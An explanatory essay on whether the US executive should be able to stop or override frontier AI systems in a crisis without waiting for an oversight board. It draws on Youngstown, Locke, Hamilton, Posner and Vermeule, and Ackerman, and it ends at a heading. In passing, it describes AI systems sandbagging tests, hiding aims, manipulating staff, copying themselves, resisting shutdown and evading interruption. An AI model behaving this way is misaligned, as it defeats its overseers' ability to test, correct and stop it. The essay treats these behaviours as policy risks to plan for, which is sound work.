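# Whether fast AI crises justify executive emergency action over board procedures

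## What an AI emergency is and what board procedures are for

Emergency control of AI concerns who may order a dangerous AI system stopped or restricted when there is no time for the usual steps. Suppose an AI system is causing serious harm, or soon will. The board that oversees it must notify every member, meet a minimum attendance and hold a vote before it can order anything. An official in the executive branch, the part of government that answers to the president, has the same information and wants to act at once. The harm may become permanent if the official waits for the board, but acting alone sets a precedent for later officials to bypass it, perhaps with a weaker reason.

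An oversight board is a body that decides by vote and judges an AI project independently of the people who run it. The debate is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One camp holds that only the executive can move fast enough in a crisis, and so should have emergency power over AI, meaning legal authority to act at once and skip steps that the law normally requires. Another camp objects that officials would declare emergencies whenever review is inconvenient. As a compromise, a legislature could give the board its own emergency powers before any crisis, or let the executive act under a statute that makes each order expire.

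### When a situation counts as an emergency

A situation is an AI emergency if it threatens serious harm, the harm will arrive or become permanent before the overseers could decide by their ordinary procedures, and some available action can still prevent or reduce it.

Lawmakers have proposed numbers for the first test. The July text of a House bill, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. That is a high bar, and a short pause might reasonably require less. A harder question is whether the harm must already have happened. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, compares a federal draft with the frontier AI laws of California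 and New York. The state laws' definition of a "critical safety incident" generally requires actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, but it also covers a model that uses deception to evade its developer's controls. The federal draft does not require actual harm, and it leaves out the deception scenario. An emergency rule has to cover threatened harm, or it would come too late to be useful, but a forecast of harm is easier to exaggerate than an injury that has already happened.

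Whether an incident moves too fast for the board depends on the board's procedures as much as on the danger. An incident that unfolds over a week is an emergency if the board must give ten days' notice of a meeting, but ordinary business if its members can vote by telephone within two hours.

The last test is partly technical, because an order to shut down an AI system does little if the company cannot carry it out. A supporter of the AI Kill Switch Act, quoted in the Office of Rep. Lieu's announcement of the bill, said no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut one down.

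### Four cases

The first case is an AI agent, a model that acts on its own by running code or logging in to other computers, loose on networks that its developer does not control. This is no longer hypothetical. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that news of AI models hacking into government databases was increasingly common by September 2026. An agent that is damaging hospitals or power companies passes all three tests as long as it still runs on its developer's machines, because the developer can cut it off. It is harder to stop if it has copied itself elsewhere. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud computers. A government would need to know who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, whom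 to consult, and what legal power could force a shutdown. Action can still help then, but it has to reach the cloud company as well as the developer.

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model. While a thief is still copying them, cutting the connection passes every test. Once the copy is complete, ordering the developer to stop running the model does not affect the thief's version, so the order fails the test of useful action even though the harm may be grave and close. Other steps, such as finding the thief's servers or warning likely targets, may still pass. Whether a situation counts as an emergency therefore depends on the action proposed, and showing that a theft is urgent does not show that a particular order would help.

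The third case is a newly found way to misuse a released model, such as a prompt that gets it to help with a biological weapon. Most of the disagreement will be about how serious it is, since people find ways around models' safeguards all the time and few of them matter much. If this one does matter, there is little time to act because the method can spread in hours. Whether action can help depends on how the company released the model. A company that runs the model on its own computers can restrict access or block the method, but if it has published the weights for anyone to download, nobody can recall them. The law is limited in a similar way. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, by the legal research group LawAI, finds that US export rules generally do not reach software that its makers have already published without restriction.

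Officials also describe a rival country's lead in AI as an urgent danger. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, frames the question as "which nation wins the race". The harm could well be serious, but it is not urgent enough to be an emergency. A lead builds up over months or years through chips, research and engineering, and a board that takes a week to vote does not change who is ahead.

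AI might, however, speed up AI research so much that a week matters. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) is a design for a US government project to build human-level AI. It describes the idea that a system could improve itself far beyond human ability within hours or even minutes as speculative but not thoroughly rebutted. But it raises this possibility as a reason to let staff halt a system immediately, which does not help an official who wants to skip the safety check to stay ahead. An actual attack by the rival could pass all three tests, but the emergency would then be the attack, not the risk of falling behind.

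### What each procedure protects against

Board procedures are the requirements for notice, quorum, deliberation, a vote and written reasons that a board must meet before it acts. Each guards against a particular way a decision can go wrong, though in a crisis some of them merely cause delay.

Notice means telling every member, and usually the company concerned, that a decision is coming. It prevents a chair from calling a meeting when only members who agree with the chair can attend. It also gives the company a chance to correct an error, for example by explaining that suspicious traffic came from an authorised security test.

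A quorum is the smallest number of members who must take part for a decision to be valid. Without this rule, two members out of seven could act for the whole board. The rule takes time to satisfy, and it also lets whoever appoints the members disable the board by leaving seats empty.

Deliberation matters for AI because the evidence is easy to misread. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that models can learn to tell a test from real use, and may then underperform on purpose or hide their aims, so a reassuring test result can mean little. An official relying on a single summary is more likely to miss this than several specialists who question each other.

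A vote guards against bad decisions because several people would have to be mistaken, bribed or frightened at once. That works only if they are not all the same sort of person. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the US nuclear weapons facilities, has up to five members, no more than three from one party, and by statute they must be experts in nuclear safety. With AI, there is also a risk that the system might persuade someone to make a bad decision. Hastings-Woodhouse would keep the staff member who holds the off switch away from the model while on duty, in case it has learned to manipulate people. A vote offers some of the same protection, since the model would have to persuade a majority. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a simple majority for reversible matters, such as approving a new test, and a supermajority for consequential ones, such as resuming training after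 a pause.

Written reasons let a court or legislature check the decision later. They commit the board to a stated ground, which makes it easier to expose a pretext, a stated reason that hides the real one. A board can halt a system in the evening and publish its reasons the next day, but notice loses most of its value if it comes after the order.

Board procedures count for little if the president can dismiss members at will. This is why people call for removal protection, a rule that the president can dismiss members only for stated causes such as neglect of duty.

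### Stop orders and override orders

"Emergency action" can mean two different kinds of order. A stop order halts or restricts an AI system, while an override order lets a system go ahead although the board has blocked it or has not yet approved it. If a stop order is a mistake, the developer loses time and money and customers lose a service, but the board can usually lift the order. A mistaken override may cause harm that cannot be undone.

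In Hastings-Woodhouse's design, any member of the technical staff who suspects an extreme and imminent risk can halt a training run. The staff member might then have to send a written justification to the project's internal monitors within an hour, and a credible threat would go to the board and a senior executive official within several more hours. The president can also order an immediate halt. If the concern is not settled lower down, the board has the final say on restarting.

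Stops can also be misused. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that an insider could use a false alarm to sabotage the project, and a president could use a stop order to punish a company. A more cautious variant would let staff only request a pause, which would then be reviewed quickly. An override can occasionally pass the three tests. Suppose a board has blocked a model that finds security flaws, and a cyberattack begins whose damage only this model can help repair. The harm is serious, hours matter, and overriding the board would work. But the official has to show that this particular model is needed, not just that something terrible is happening.

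It also matters whether the board oversees private developers or a project run by the state. In a state project, the executive is the operator, and if it can also claim an emergency, it judges its own work.

| Emergency act by the executive | Board oversees private developers | Board oversees a state-run project |
|---|---|---|
| Stop order | The government coerces a company and needs legal authority to do it. Main risk: punishment or favouritism. | The operator switches off its own machine. Main risk: lost time. |
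| Override order | The government frees a company from the board's block. Main risk: a favour to an ally. | The operator clears itself. The board's check disappears when it matters most. |

The bottom-right cell is the worst of the four, and nuclear safety offers an uncomfortable precedent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets binding rules for commercial reactors. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the government's own weapons sites, can only make recommendations, which the Department of Energy must respond to but may reject. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give an AI board binding authority, partly because a project that fears being overtaken by adversaries may accept some risk of catastrophe.

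### Speed, and who supplies it

Supporters of executive action often argue that the president must act because AI crises move in hours and boards take weeks. This argument combines two claims, that somebody has to act before the board can complete its ordinary steps and that this must be the executive. The first claim doesn't imply the second. The developer's own engineers may be quicker than anyone in government, and a board could keep a duty officer, a member on call who may act alone until the board can meet.

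The executive also needs preparation to act fast. In a pilot study, Mengesha and colleagues rated whether governments could use particular capabilities in the time a given AI crisis would allow. In the vast majority of cases they could not, unless they had prepared beforehand. The pilot rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, so it supports the direction of the finding but no exact figure. In 1959 the United States set up CRITIC, a system to carry urgent intelligence warnings to the president and other top officials. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that in its first year the system cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The presidency's powers stayed the same, so the gain came from preparation, which a board can also do.

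### Presidential power in an emergency

The leading US case on whether a crisis gives the president extra power is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike to begin on April 9, 1952. President Harry Truman believed a stoppage would endanger national defence. A few hours before the strike was due to start, he issued Executive Order 10340, which directed Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Truman reported this to Congress the next morning and again twelve days later, but Congress took no action. The companies sued. A district court ruled for them on April 30, and the Supreme Court did the same by six votes to three on June 2, just under eight weeks after the seizure.

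Truman's lawyers did not claim that any statute authorised the order. Two statutes allowed the government to take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted it had not met them. It dismissed the procedure in one of the statutes as too "time-consuming" for the crisis. Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, held that a president's power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and found it in neither. Black also pointed out that in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected emergency seizure as a way to settle labour disputes.

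Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result and added a scheme that lawyers still use. It sorts presidential acts by their relation to Congress:

1. The president acts with the express or implied authorisation of Congress. Power is at its maximum, because it combines the president's own authority with all that Congress can delegate.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority. The president has only the powers of the office, in a "zone of twilight" where Congress may hold power as well, and where the outcome tends to depend on events more than on legal theory.
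3. The president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. Power is at its lowest, and a court can uphold the act only by finding that Congress has no say in the matter.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category, since Congress had already laid down other ways of dealing with such situations.

Which category an AI emergency order falls into depends on what Congress has enacted. LawAI's survey, which dates from before 2025, rated the Defense Production Act and export controls among the most promising existing powers over frontier models. Under the export rules, the Commerce Department can send a company an "is-informed" letter telling it that a certain action needs a licence. An official who uses such a power claims the first category, and opponents will answer that the statute does not authorize the order. People already disagree in this way about the June 2026 order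 that forced two Anthropic models out of public access. That order is part of what the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes as presidential control over model releases without explicit authority from Congress. If Congress created a board and made its emergency procedure the only lawful route, a president who went around it would be in the third category, where Truman lost.

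No US statute yet creates an AI oversight board with power to stop a model. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 4, 2026), Hashim, Irwin and Ford counted three serious frontier AI bills, all still proposals, that would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. In September, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had asked the Senate to pass a bill for an AI Safety Board by unanimous consent, but Senator Ted Cruz objected. Executive Order 14409 provides for review of frontier models before release, but the review is voluntary, and five Democratic senators complained in August that its standards were opaque (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The newest federal body in the field is the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced in October.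 The Director of National Intelligence leads it, and its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary, all executive branch officials (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

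## The case for letting the executive act first

The executive branch already holds most of the US government's power over frontier models, partly because Congress has not given that power to anyone else. Supporters of executive action think this is roughly right, at least in a crisis. Their argument is much older than AI, and two of its founding texts are by writers who also wanted to limit rulers' power.

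### Locke and Hamilton

John Locke, in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), defended a power he called prerogative, which lets the executive act on its own judgement for the public good, "without the prescription of the law, and sometimes even against it". He argued that legislators cannot foresee every accident, and that the assembly that makes the laws is not always sitting and is "usually too numerous, and so too slow". In his example, the law protects an innocent man's house, but someone may have to pull it down to stop a fire next door from spreading.

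Locke let the executive use its discretion where the law is silent, but only until the legislature can conveniently meet and provide for the case. The power covers only acts for the people's good, and a disputed act is judged by whether it tends to help or hurt them. A president who stops a runaway AI agent tonight fits Locke's description fairly well if he brings the matter to Congress next week, but not if he never does.

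A century later, Alexander Hamilton, in *The Federalist 70* (1788), defended the proposed US presidency against people who wanted several executives, or one executive bound by a council. He thought one person was generally more capable of "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch" than any larger number. He argued that members of a council disagree, and that some oppose a measure only because they had no part in planning it. Hamilton accepted such disagreement in a legislature, where a quick decision is "oftener an evil than a benefit". He thought it brought no advantage in an executive and could block vital measures "in the most critical emergencies of the state".

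Hamilton also argued that a council keeps the public from learning who was responsible for a decision, because the governor can say that the council overruled him and the council can say that its members were divided. In New York the governor shared the power of appointment with a council, and after some scandalous appointments each blamed the other. Hamilton thought a single person was easier to watch, and that a council of six to a dozen members, the size people were then suggesting, was small enough for a clever leader to unite in a scheme. An AI oversight board of five or seven would be about as easy to capture.

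But Hamilton was writing about who should run the executive branch. If a board only reviews a president's order afterwards, the president still acts alone, and Hamilton's objection hardly applies. A board whose consent the president needs before stopping a model is much closer to the council he opposed. He thought his objections to such a council had "considerable weight", though less than his objections to two executives of equal rank.

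### Posner and Vermeule

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule made the best-known modern case for letting the executive act first in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They argued that government should have wide latitude to adjust policy and liberties in an emergency, that judges should not second-guess its security policy, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is the right test of an emergency measure.

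Posner and Vermeule's *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009) compares the aftermath of the September 11 attacks with the financial crisis of 2008. Congress gave the executive large new powers both times. In 2001 it authorised military force within a week and passed the Patriot Act, which widened counterterrorism powers, by October 26. In 2008 the Treasury asked for some $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets, with open-ended discretion over how to spend it. The House rejected the plan, the stock market fell sharply, and Congress then approved the core of it, along with extra powers and some oversight.

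Posner and Vermeule's explanation is that the public wants swift action, uncertainty is massive, and legislators and judges know how little they know, so they have "no real choice but to hand the reins to the executive". They call this the Schmittian view, after the German jurist Carl Schmitt, and contrast it with the Madisonian view, under which the executive may at most take interim measures until Congress meets. Locke's account of the fire is closer to the Madisonian view, so citing Locke and Schmitt together combines two different positions.

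In a later book, *The Executive Unbound*, Posner and Vermeule extended their claim about emergencies to ordinary times. The legal scholar Aziz Huq (2012), in *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, quotes their summary that "in crises, the executive governs nearly alone". They think public opinion still restrains the president, but that law does little to.

Vermeule (2014) later explained in *Optimal Abuse of Power* why a society might accept some abuse of power. Preventing every abuse would require monitors, who cost money and may abuse their own power, and would slow the government down. He concludes that looser checks become more worthwhile as the world changes faster, even though officials will abuse their power more. He also points out that restraining officials leaves private power unchecked. He was writing about everyday regulation, but that point also applies to AI, because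 while a board gathers a quorum, the company decides whether its model keeps running.

Combined, these writers supply an argument with five premises:

1. In a fast crisis, delay costs lives.
2. One person can decide faster than several.
3. The executive has the intelligence, the agencies and the force needed to act.
4. Some responses work only if they stay secret until they happen.
5. Voters can hold one person responsible more easily than a group.

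The conclusion is that the executive should be free to act before a board has finished its procedures.

### The argument applied to AI

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) made an early version of this argument about AI in *AI Emergency Preparedness*. They asked how well the US government could detect and respond to an AI system escaping human control, a foreign actor stealing a powerful model's weights, and users bypassing a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons.

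In the loss-of-control scenario described by Wasil and colleagues, a company has a model that speeds up its AI research about tenfold. Competitive pressure leads the company to hand much of the research to the model, and progress accelerates until nobody can control it. The system becomes able to copy itself, resist shutdown and win over employees. Evaluators believe it is nearly able to deceive them reliably, and that they could not tell if it were already lying. A board that asked for another round of tests would lose time and might learn nothing. Wasil and colleagues recommend an AI emergency response unit, hotlines, regular drills, and plans with agreed triggers for acting. They drew their approach from fields such as counter-terrorism and pandemic preparedness, where the executive usually leads.

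Ortega (2025) proposes in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* that, before releasing a frontier model, a company should have to write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable risk to national security. Any event that weakens a claim in that case would count as an incident. The company would have to notify a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at most, and the agency could then coordinate emergency containment.

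Ortega warns that a cyberattack could bring down an electricity grid within hours. If so, a company that took its full 24 hours to report could cause a longer delay than a slow board would. Ortega also leaves open what kind of agency should receive the report. The proposal is modeled partly on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which is a five-member board. It therefore supports quick government action without settling whether the president or a board should take it.

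*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) finds that the United States has not decided who may halt a running AI system. Of the forty AI governance instruments Perez surveyed from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, only seven contained binding requirements about stopping. Supporters of executive action can reasonably argue that somebody has to fill the gap and that the executive is already in a position to do so.

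Legal authority is only part of what is missing, though. Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that remained in the analysis. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and AI agents. An emergency power would help with the first group, but a president cannot make a company use a shutdown mechanism it has not built.

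China has gone further in bringing AI into state emergency management. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents with earthquakes and infectious diseases among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. In September 2025, the national standards committee TC260 issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services, which sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The guidelines follow the four phases that Chinese law uses for other disasters: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery.

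This approach is attractive because agencies that have handled floods and epidemics do not need to invent a chain of command for AI. But the plan is weak evidence that executives are faster. Zhang and colleagues call the mechanisms for AI emergency preparedness underdeveloped and say that current rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. They want regulators to make developers commit in advance to what they will do when a model reaches a dangerous capability.

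### The case for override orders

Supporters can extend this argument from stop orders to override orders, and cyber defence is the best example. A model that finds software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders. Perez describes how Anthropic gave one such model, Claude Mythos 5, only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers.

If a board has blocked a model that defenders could use when a cyberattack begins, and the attacker has a stolen or foreign model of similar ability, the block holds back only the defenders. In July 2026, defenders already had trouble with AI models that refused their requests, and a halt would take the model away completely. Waiting a day for the board to reconsider could mean a day of attacks that the defenders could have stopped.

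In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew the model from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality. This is the clearest recent example of a government order taking an AI model from defenders, and it came from the executive. An official acting quickly may not notice who depends on a model. But a board could make the same mistake, and a president could correct it sooner, so the example does not defeat the case for executive overrides. A sensible override would also be narrow, restoring the model only to vetted defenders.

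### Weighing delay against error

Nobody can measure the costs of waiting and of haste exactly, but a simple formula shows how they combine. Acting without the board is better when

**p × L × t > e × C**

The expected harm from waiting for the board is pLt, where p is the chance that the threat is real, L is the harm it does per hour, and t is the number of hours the board needs. The expected added harm from acting without the board is eC, where e is the added chance of a mistaken order and C is the harm such an order does.

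These figures are invented. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI agent is really attacking payment systems, and that a real attack does $10 million of damage an hour. Acting without the board raises the chance of a mistaken order by 10 percentage points, and a mistaken order costs $100 million.

| Invented case | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of haste | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
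| Stop order, board needs 24 hours | 0.2 × $10m × 24 = $48m | 0.1 × $100m = $10m | Act first |
| Stop order, board needs 2 hours | 0.2 × $10m × 2 = $4m | $10m | Wait |
| Stop order, board needs 2 hours, harm is $50m an hour | 0.2 × $50m × 2 = $20m | $10m | Act first |
| Override order, board needs 24 hours, a mistake costs $1bn | $48m | 0.1 × $1bn = $100m | Wait |

If the board takes 2 hours instead of 24, the calculation favors waiting for its decision over letting the executive act first, even though the threat is just as dangerous. With the original figures, the two options break even when the board takes five hours. A legislature worried about slow boards can therefore either let the executive bypass them or make them faster.

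The third row illustrates Vermeule's point about pace. If AI attacks do enough damage per hour, even a board that decides in two hours is too slow. The last row shows why overrides are harder to justify. A mistaken override can release something that nobody can recall, so C is larger, and e is probably larger too, since the board has already reviewed the system and decided against it. In an override, p also has to be the chance both that the threat is real and that this particular model would help.

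The formula favors the executive in one way, because it assumes that the executive decides instantly. If the board needs 24 hours and the executive needs 20, acting first saves only four hours. The expected cost of waiting then falls to $8 million, and waiting is again the better choice.

In another way it is too harsh, because it is based on a fixed cost for a mistaken stop. Suppose a mistaken stop costs $4 million an hour and the board can lift it as soon as it meets. The expected cost of acting first is then 10% of $4 million, or $400,000 an hour, against $2 million an hour for waiting, so acting first is better however long the board takes. This is a good reason to let someone stop a system at once and have the board review the order quickly, though that person could be the board's own duty officer.

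The formula also assumes that harm builds up steadily. If a thief will finish copying a model's weights in an hour, nearly all the loss comes in that hour, and a board that takes two hours to act is no more useful than one that takes a day.

### Objections and replies

Delaying an emergency stop can kill people, but so can the stop itself. Perez's simplest example is the red button beside an escalator. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. But an escalator that stops without warning can also injure the people on it, and stopping an AI system that hospitals or power companies rely on could harm many more. The reply is that people can usually restart a service but cannot undo a death. That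 is a fair reply for a chatbot, but it is much weaker for a model that runs part of a power grid, because shutting the model down could itself cause deaths.

**One person decides faster than several.** Supporters can point to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's members had to deliberate during the emergency. Executives can be slow too, and before CRITIC, urgent intelligence was slow to reach the White House. They also deliberate. The new Super Intelligence Force is a committee of senior officials, each with a department's interests to defend. Supporters can answer that a president can end the discussion at any moment, whereas a board without a quorum cannot decide anything.

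A deeper objection is that speed is the wrong thing to maximise. In *In Case of Emergency*, the law professor Stephen Holmes (2009) describes two nurses preparing a blood transfusion for his daughter, who was in a coma. One read the blood type from the bag and the other read it from the chart, then they swapped and repeated the check. This took precious seconds, but they did it because people under pressure make fatal mistakes. Holmes argues that urgency is a reason to follow rules, since there is no time to think afresh.

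Defenders of discretion reply that national emergencies, unlike transfusions, differ from one another. Holmes accepts that some rules would get in the way, but answers that the people responding are alike in that they freeze, fixate or panic under stress and are slow to admit mistakes. Posner and Vermeule disagree about panic. According to the Brennan Center's review of *Terror in the Balance*, they think critics have not properly examined the claim that panic drives executive responses.

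Holmes has the stronger argument, but the nurses' check in his example took two people a few seconds. It supports requiring a short checklist and a second person's agreement rather than a full board procedure. A president's staff could adopt both requirements.

**The executive has the intelligence, the agencies and the force.** With AI, however, much of the crucial information is inside private companies. In the scenario by Wasil and colleagues, some employees are worried about the new system but do not know whom in government to contact. They propose regular staff interviews and government auditors inside the companies, assuming that officials would otherwise miss the warning signs. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, stopped an intrusion with its own defences. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later, according to Perez.

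The executive can do things no company can, such as compelling a cloud provider to act, working with foreign governments, or combining reports from several companies with secret intelligence. A board would need executive agencies to carry out most of its orders. But this only shows that the executive should enforce the orders, not that it should make the decisions, since courts make binding decisions without police of their own.

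The executive may also lack the legal power to act. In 2008, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson explained that the Federal Reserve had reached the limits of its authority, and on September 25 he knelt before House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and pleaded for Congress to act. Huq asks why he would do that if law did not constrain the executive. Posner and Vermeule answer that Congress pushed back only a little and that events and executive proposals drove the outcome. Both sides have a point, since Congress gave the Treasury most of what it wanted but the Treasury could not spend the money until Congress approved it.

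**Secrecy can matter.** If investigators are watching a thief copy a model's weights, a public meeting notice would warn the thief. Perez notes that a sufficiently capable AI system can act strategically to avoid interruption, so notifying the company might also alert the system the government is trying to stop, for instance if it can read staff email. A few board members with security clearances can keep a secret too, however. Hamilton would rightly answer that every extra person makes a leak more likely, but a president also tells advisers, lawyers and agency heads, and adding one duty officer to that group changes little.

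**Voters can hold one person to account.** A presidential election is a single vote on thousands of decisions, so few people will choose a candidate because of one order about one AI model. A president in a second term does not face another election. Vermeule counters, in an interview with Seth Stern (2011), that modern presidents are "slaves to opinion polls" between elections and also care about their legacy. According to *Law & Liberty*'s review of *The Executive Unbound*, the book credits politics and public opinion with blocking at least the "most lurid" abuses, but most bad emergency orders would be less lurid than that. A reviewer in *The Austrian* adds that a president may sincerely want the public good and still be badly mistaken about how to achieve it, so voters who judge presidents by their sincerity will miss the mistake.

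Secrecy also weakens accountability, because voters cannot judge an order if the government hides the evidence for it. Perez notes that the government never published the June 2026 directive or stated its legal basis. But a board can easily remedy Hamilton's complaint that council members can hide behind the group, by publishing how each member voted and why. Voters would then know whom to blame, though they still could not remove the members.

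Huq thinks law and politics restrain presidents together. Public opinion works better when a statute has set a limit that people can see a president crossing. Locke saw the danger of having no such limit. He repeated an old saying that the reigns of good princes were the most dangerous to their people's liberties. Subjects let a good prince act outside the law because he used the freedom well, and later rulers claimed the same freedom as a right. Locke thought that if a ruler abused this freedom and could also decide whether the legislature met, there was "no judge on earth" to settle the dispute.

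## The case that emergency power becomes a standing pretext

Locke's saying about good princes describes a danger that exists even when nobody is wicked. Opponents of executive emergency power over AI argue similarly that a fairly honest official who can declare an emergency, and who gains by doing so, will declare too many. The people who deal with that official will then adjust, until the emergency route is the ordinary one.

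### How the exception becomes routine

Suppose Congress passes a law that lets the president restrict a frontier model, or release one that an oversight board has blocked, after finding "an urgent threat to national security". Each order lasts 30 days, and the president can renew it.

Under this law, the person who decides whether an emergency exists also gains extra power if it does. Justice Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, the steel seizure case, wrote that the framers of the US Constitution knew how emergencies "afford a ready pretext for usurpation". He suspected they had also foreseen that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies", since someone who gains power only in an emergency has a reason to declare one.

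The Roman Republic gave its leaders a reason not to declare emergencies. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) describes how the Senate could propose that the consuls, Rome's two chief executives, appoint a dictator for up to six months. A consul could not appoint himself, so calling an emergency cost him power. Rome had about ninety dictators in three hundred years, and none stayed past the limit.

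The trigger in the invented law is also vague, and a vague trigger can produce mostly false alarms without anyone lying. Suppose that skipping the board would be convenient on 100 occasions in a year, and that two of them are real emergencies. The official recognises both, but also mistakes 5% of the other 98 for emergencies. That makes about five false emergencies and two real ones, so more than two-thirds of the declarations are wrong even though the official judged 95% of the occasions correctly.

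Critics will struggle to identify false claims of emergency, because much of the evidence about an AI system is classified or a company's trade secret. Judges may see little more than the critics do, and they know that a wrong ruling could lead to deaths, so they tend to defer to the executive. Ackerman describes a cycle in which courts permit harsh measures during a crisis and regret it long afterwards. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Congress did not compensate the victims until 1988, and a company that loses its main product for two months needs a remedy much sooner.

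The president can renew the order with a signature, but Congress may find it much harder to end. If ending an emergency requires a new law, the president can veto it, and just over a third of either chamber can then keep the emergency in force. Jackson compared how three European systems controlled emergency powers. Germany's Weimar constitution let the president suspend rights without parliament's agreement, and governments of every political persuasion did so, more than 250 times in 13 years. In France only parliament could grant emergency powers, and it could also end them. British ministers held vast powers during both world wars, but Parliament supervised the ministers and could dismiss them.

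After an emergency order has been renewed a few times, people adapt to it. Government lawyers keep the last order as a template. Companies that want a decision lobby the White House instead of sending evidence to the board. When the opposition party wins an election, it keeps the power because its opponents got to use it. Meanwhile, the board gets fewer cases and less practice, and good staff leave. This makes the board slower, which gives the next official a better reason to go around it.

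Old orders also become legal arguments for new ones. Truman's lawyers defended the steel seizure partly by citing earlier presidents' actions, above all Roosevelt's 1941 seizure of a California aircraft plant. Jackson refused to treat that as a precedent, and added that a judge should not accept an advocate's press statements as authority, even if the judge had been that advocate.

### Why the worry is stronger with AI

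Ackerman was writing about terrorism after September 11, but part of his diagnosis fits AI closely. A war between states visibly ends in a surrender, an armistice or a treaty. A "war on terrorism" has no such moment, because nobody can be sure that the enemy network has not simply become another one. An AI race with a rival state has no such endpoint either. If the United States is ahead, officials can cite the danger of losing the lead, and if it is behind, they can cite the need to catch up. The race is too slow to be an emergency itself, but it makes almost any claim of urgency sound plausible.

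AI capabilities also keep rising, whereas a flood recedes and its emergency plainly ends. Each new frontier model can do things the last one could not, so an official can nearly always name a new danger. Many of these dangers will be real, which makes the invented or exaggerated ones harder to spot. Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, warns that fear of catastrophic AI risk could make emergency powers normal before any emergency has occurred.

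Politicians already use the word "emergency" freely. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, reported in December that the Vermont senator had made that declaration, which has no legal force because only the president can declare a national emergency. Sanders wants a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, and there is no reason to think his declaration insincere. But a president who wanted to speed AI up could declare the same emergency, citing rapid progress abroad to override a board that had halted a model because of rapid progress at home.

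Outsiders also find it harder to check claims about AI than most claims about emergencies. In 1952 anyone could see whether the steel mills were running. An official's claim that a model can help design a pathogen comes from tests that few people can run, and the results can depend on how the testers questioned the model. Publishing the details might be dangerous.

Emergency orders are easier to challenge in AI than in terrorism, because the target is often a rich company that has its own copy of the evidence and can tell a court that the government has misread a test. This safeguard works only when the company objects.

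### Why override orders are more dangerous

A company that receives a stop order loses money every day, so it will challenge a weak claim of emergency in court and in the press. An order that overrides the board to allow a model's release creates no such opponent, because the company and the official both want the release. The people it may harm do not yet know they will be affected, and could hardly sue in time.

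A stop order covers the time before the board can decide, whereas an override usually replaces a decision the board has already made. An official who dislikes that decision has a motive to declare an emergency. Later review is also less useful for an override, because the board cannot undo its effects if the company has already published the weights.

The risk is greatest when the state runs the project, because the government then judges its own claim of emergency and no outside company can object, even to an order to stop. Jackson saw a similar problem in Truman's argument that sending troops to Korea gave him the power to seize steel mills to supply them. He found no doctrine "more sinister and alarming" than one that let a president gain power at home by committing forces abroad. A government that starts a project to outpace a rival, then overrides its own safety board because the race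 is urgent, is citing urgency it helped create.

Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that human limits constrained earlier expansions of presidential power and that AI removes those limits. Presidents have always needed large numbers of people to carry out their orders, and some of those people object, resign or talk to reporters. A capable state-run AI system could do part of their work. If so, an override would skip a safety check and could also give the president a way to act without their cooperation.

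### Three ways to keep emergencies temporary

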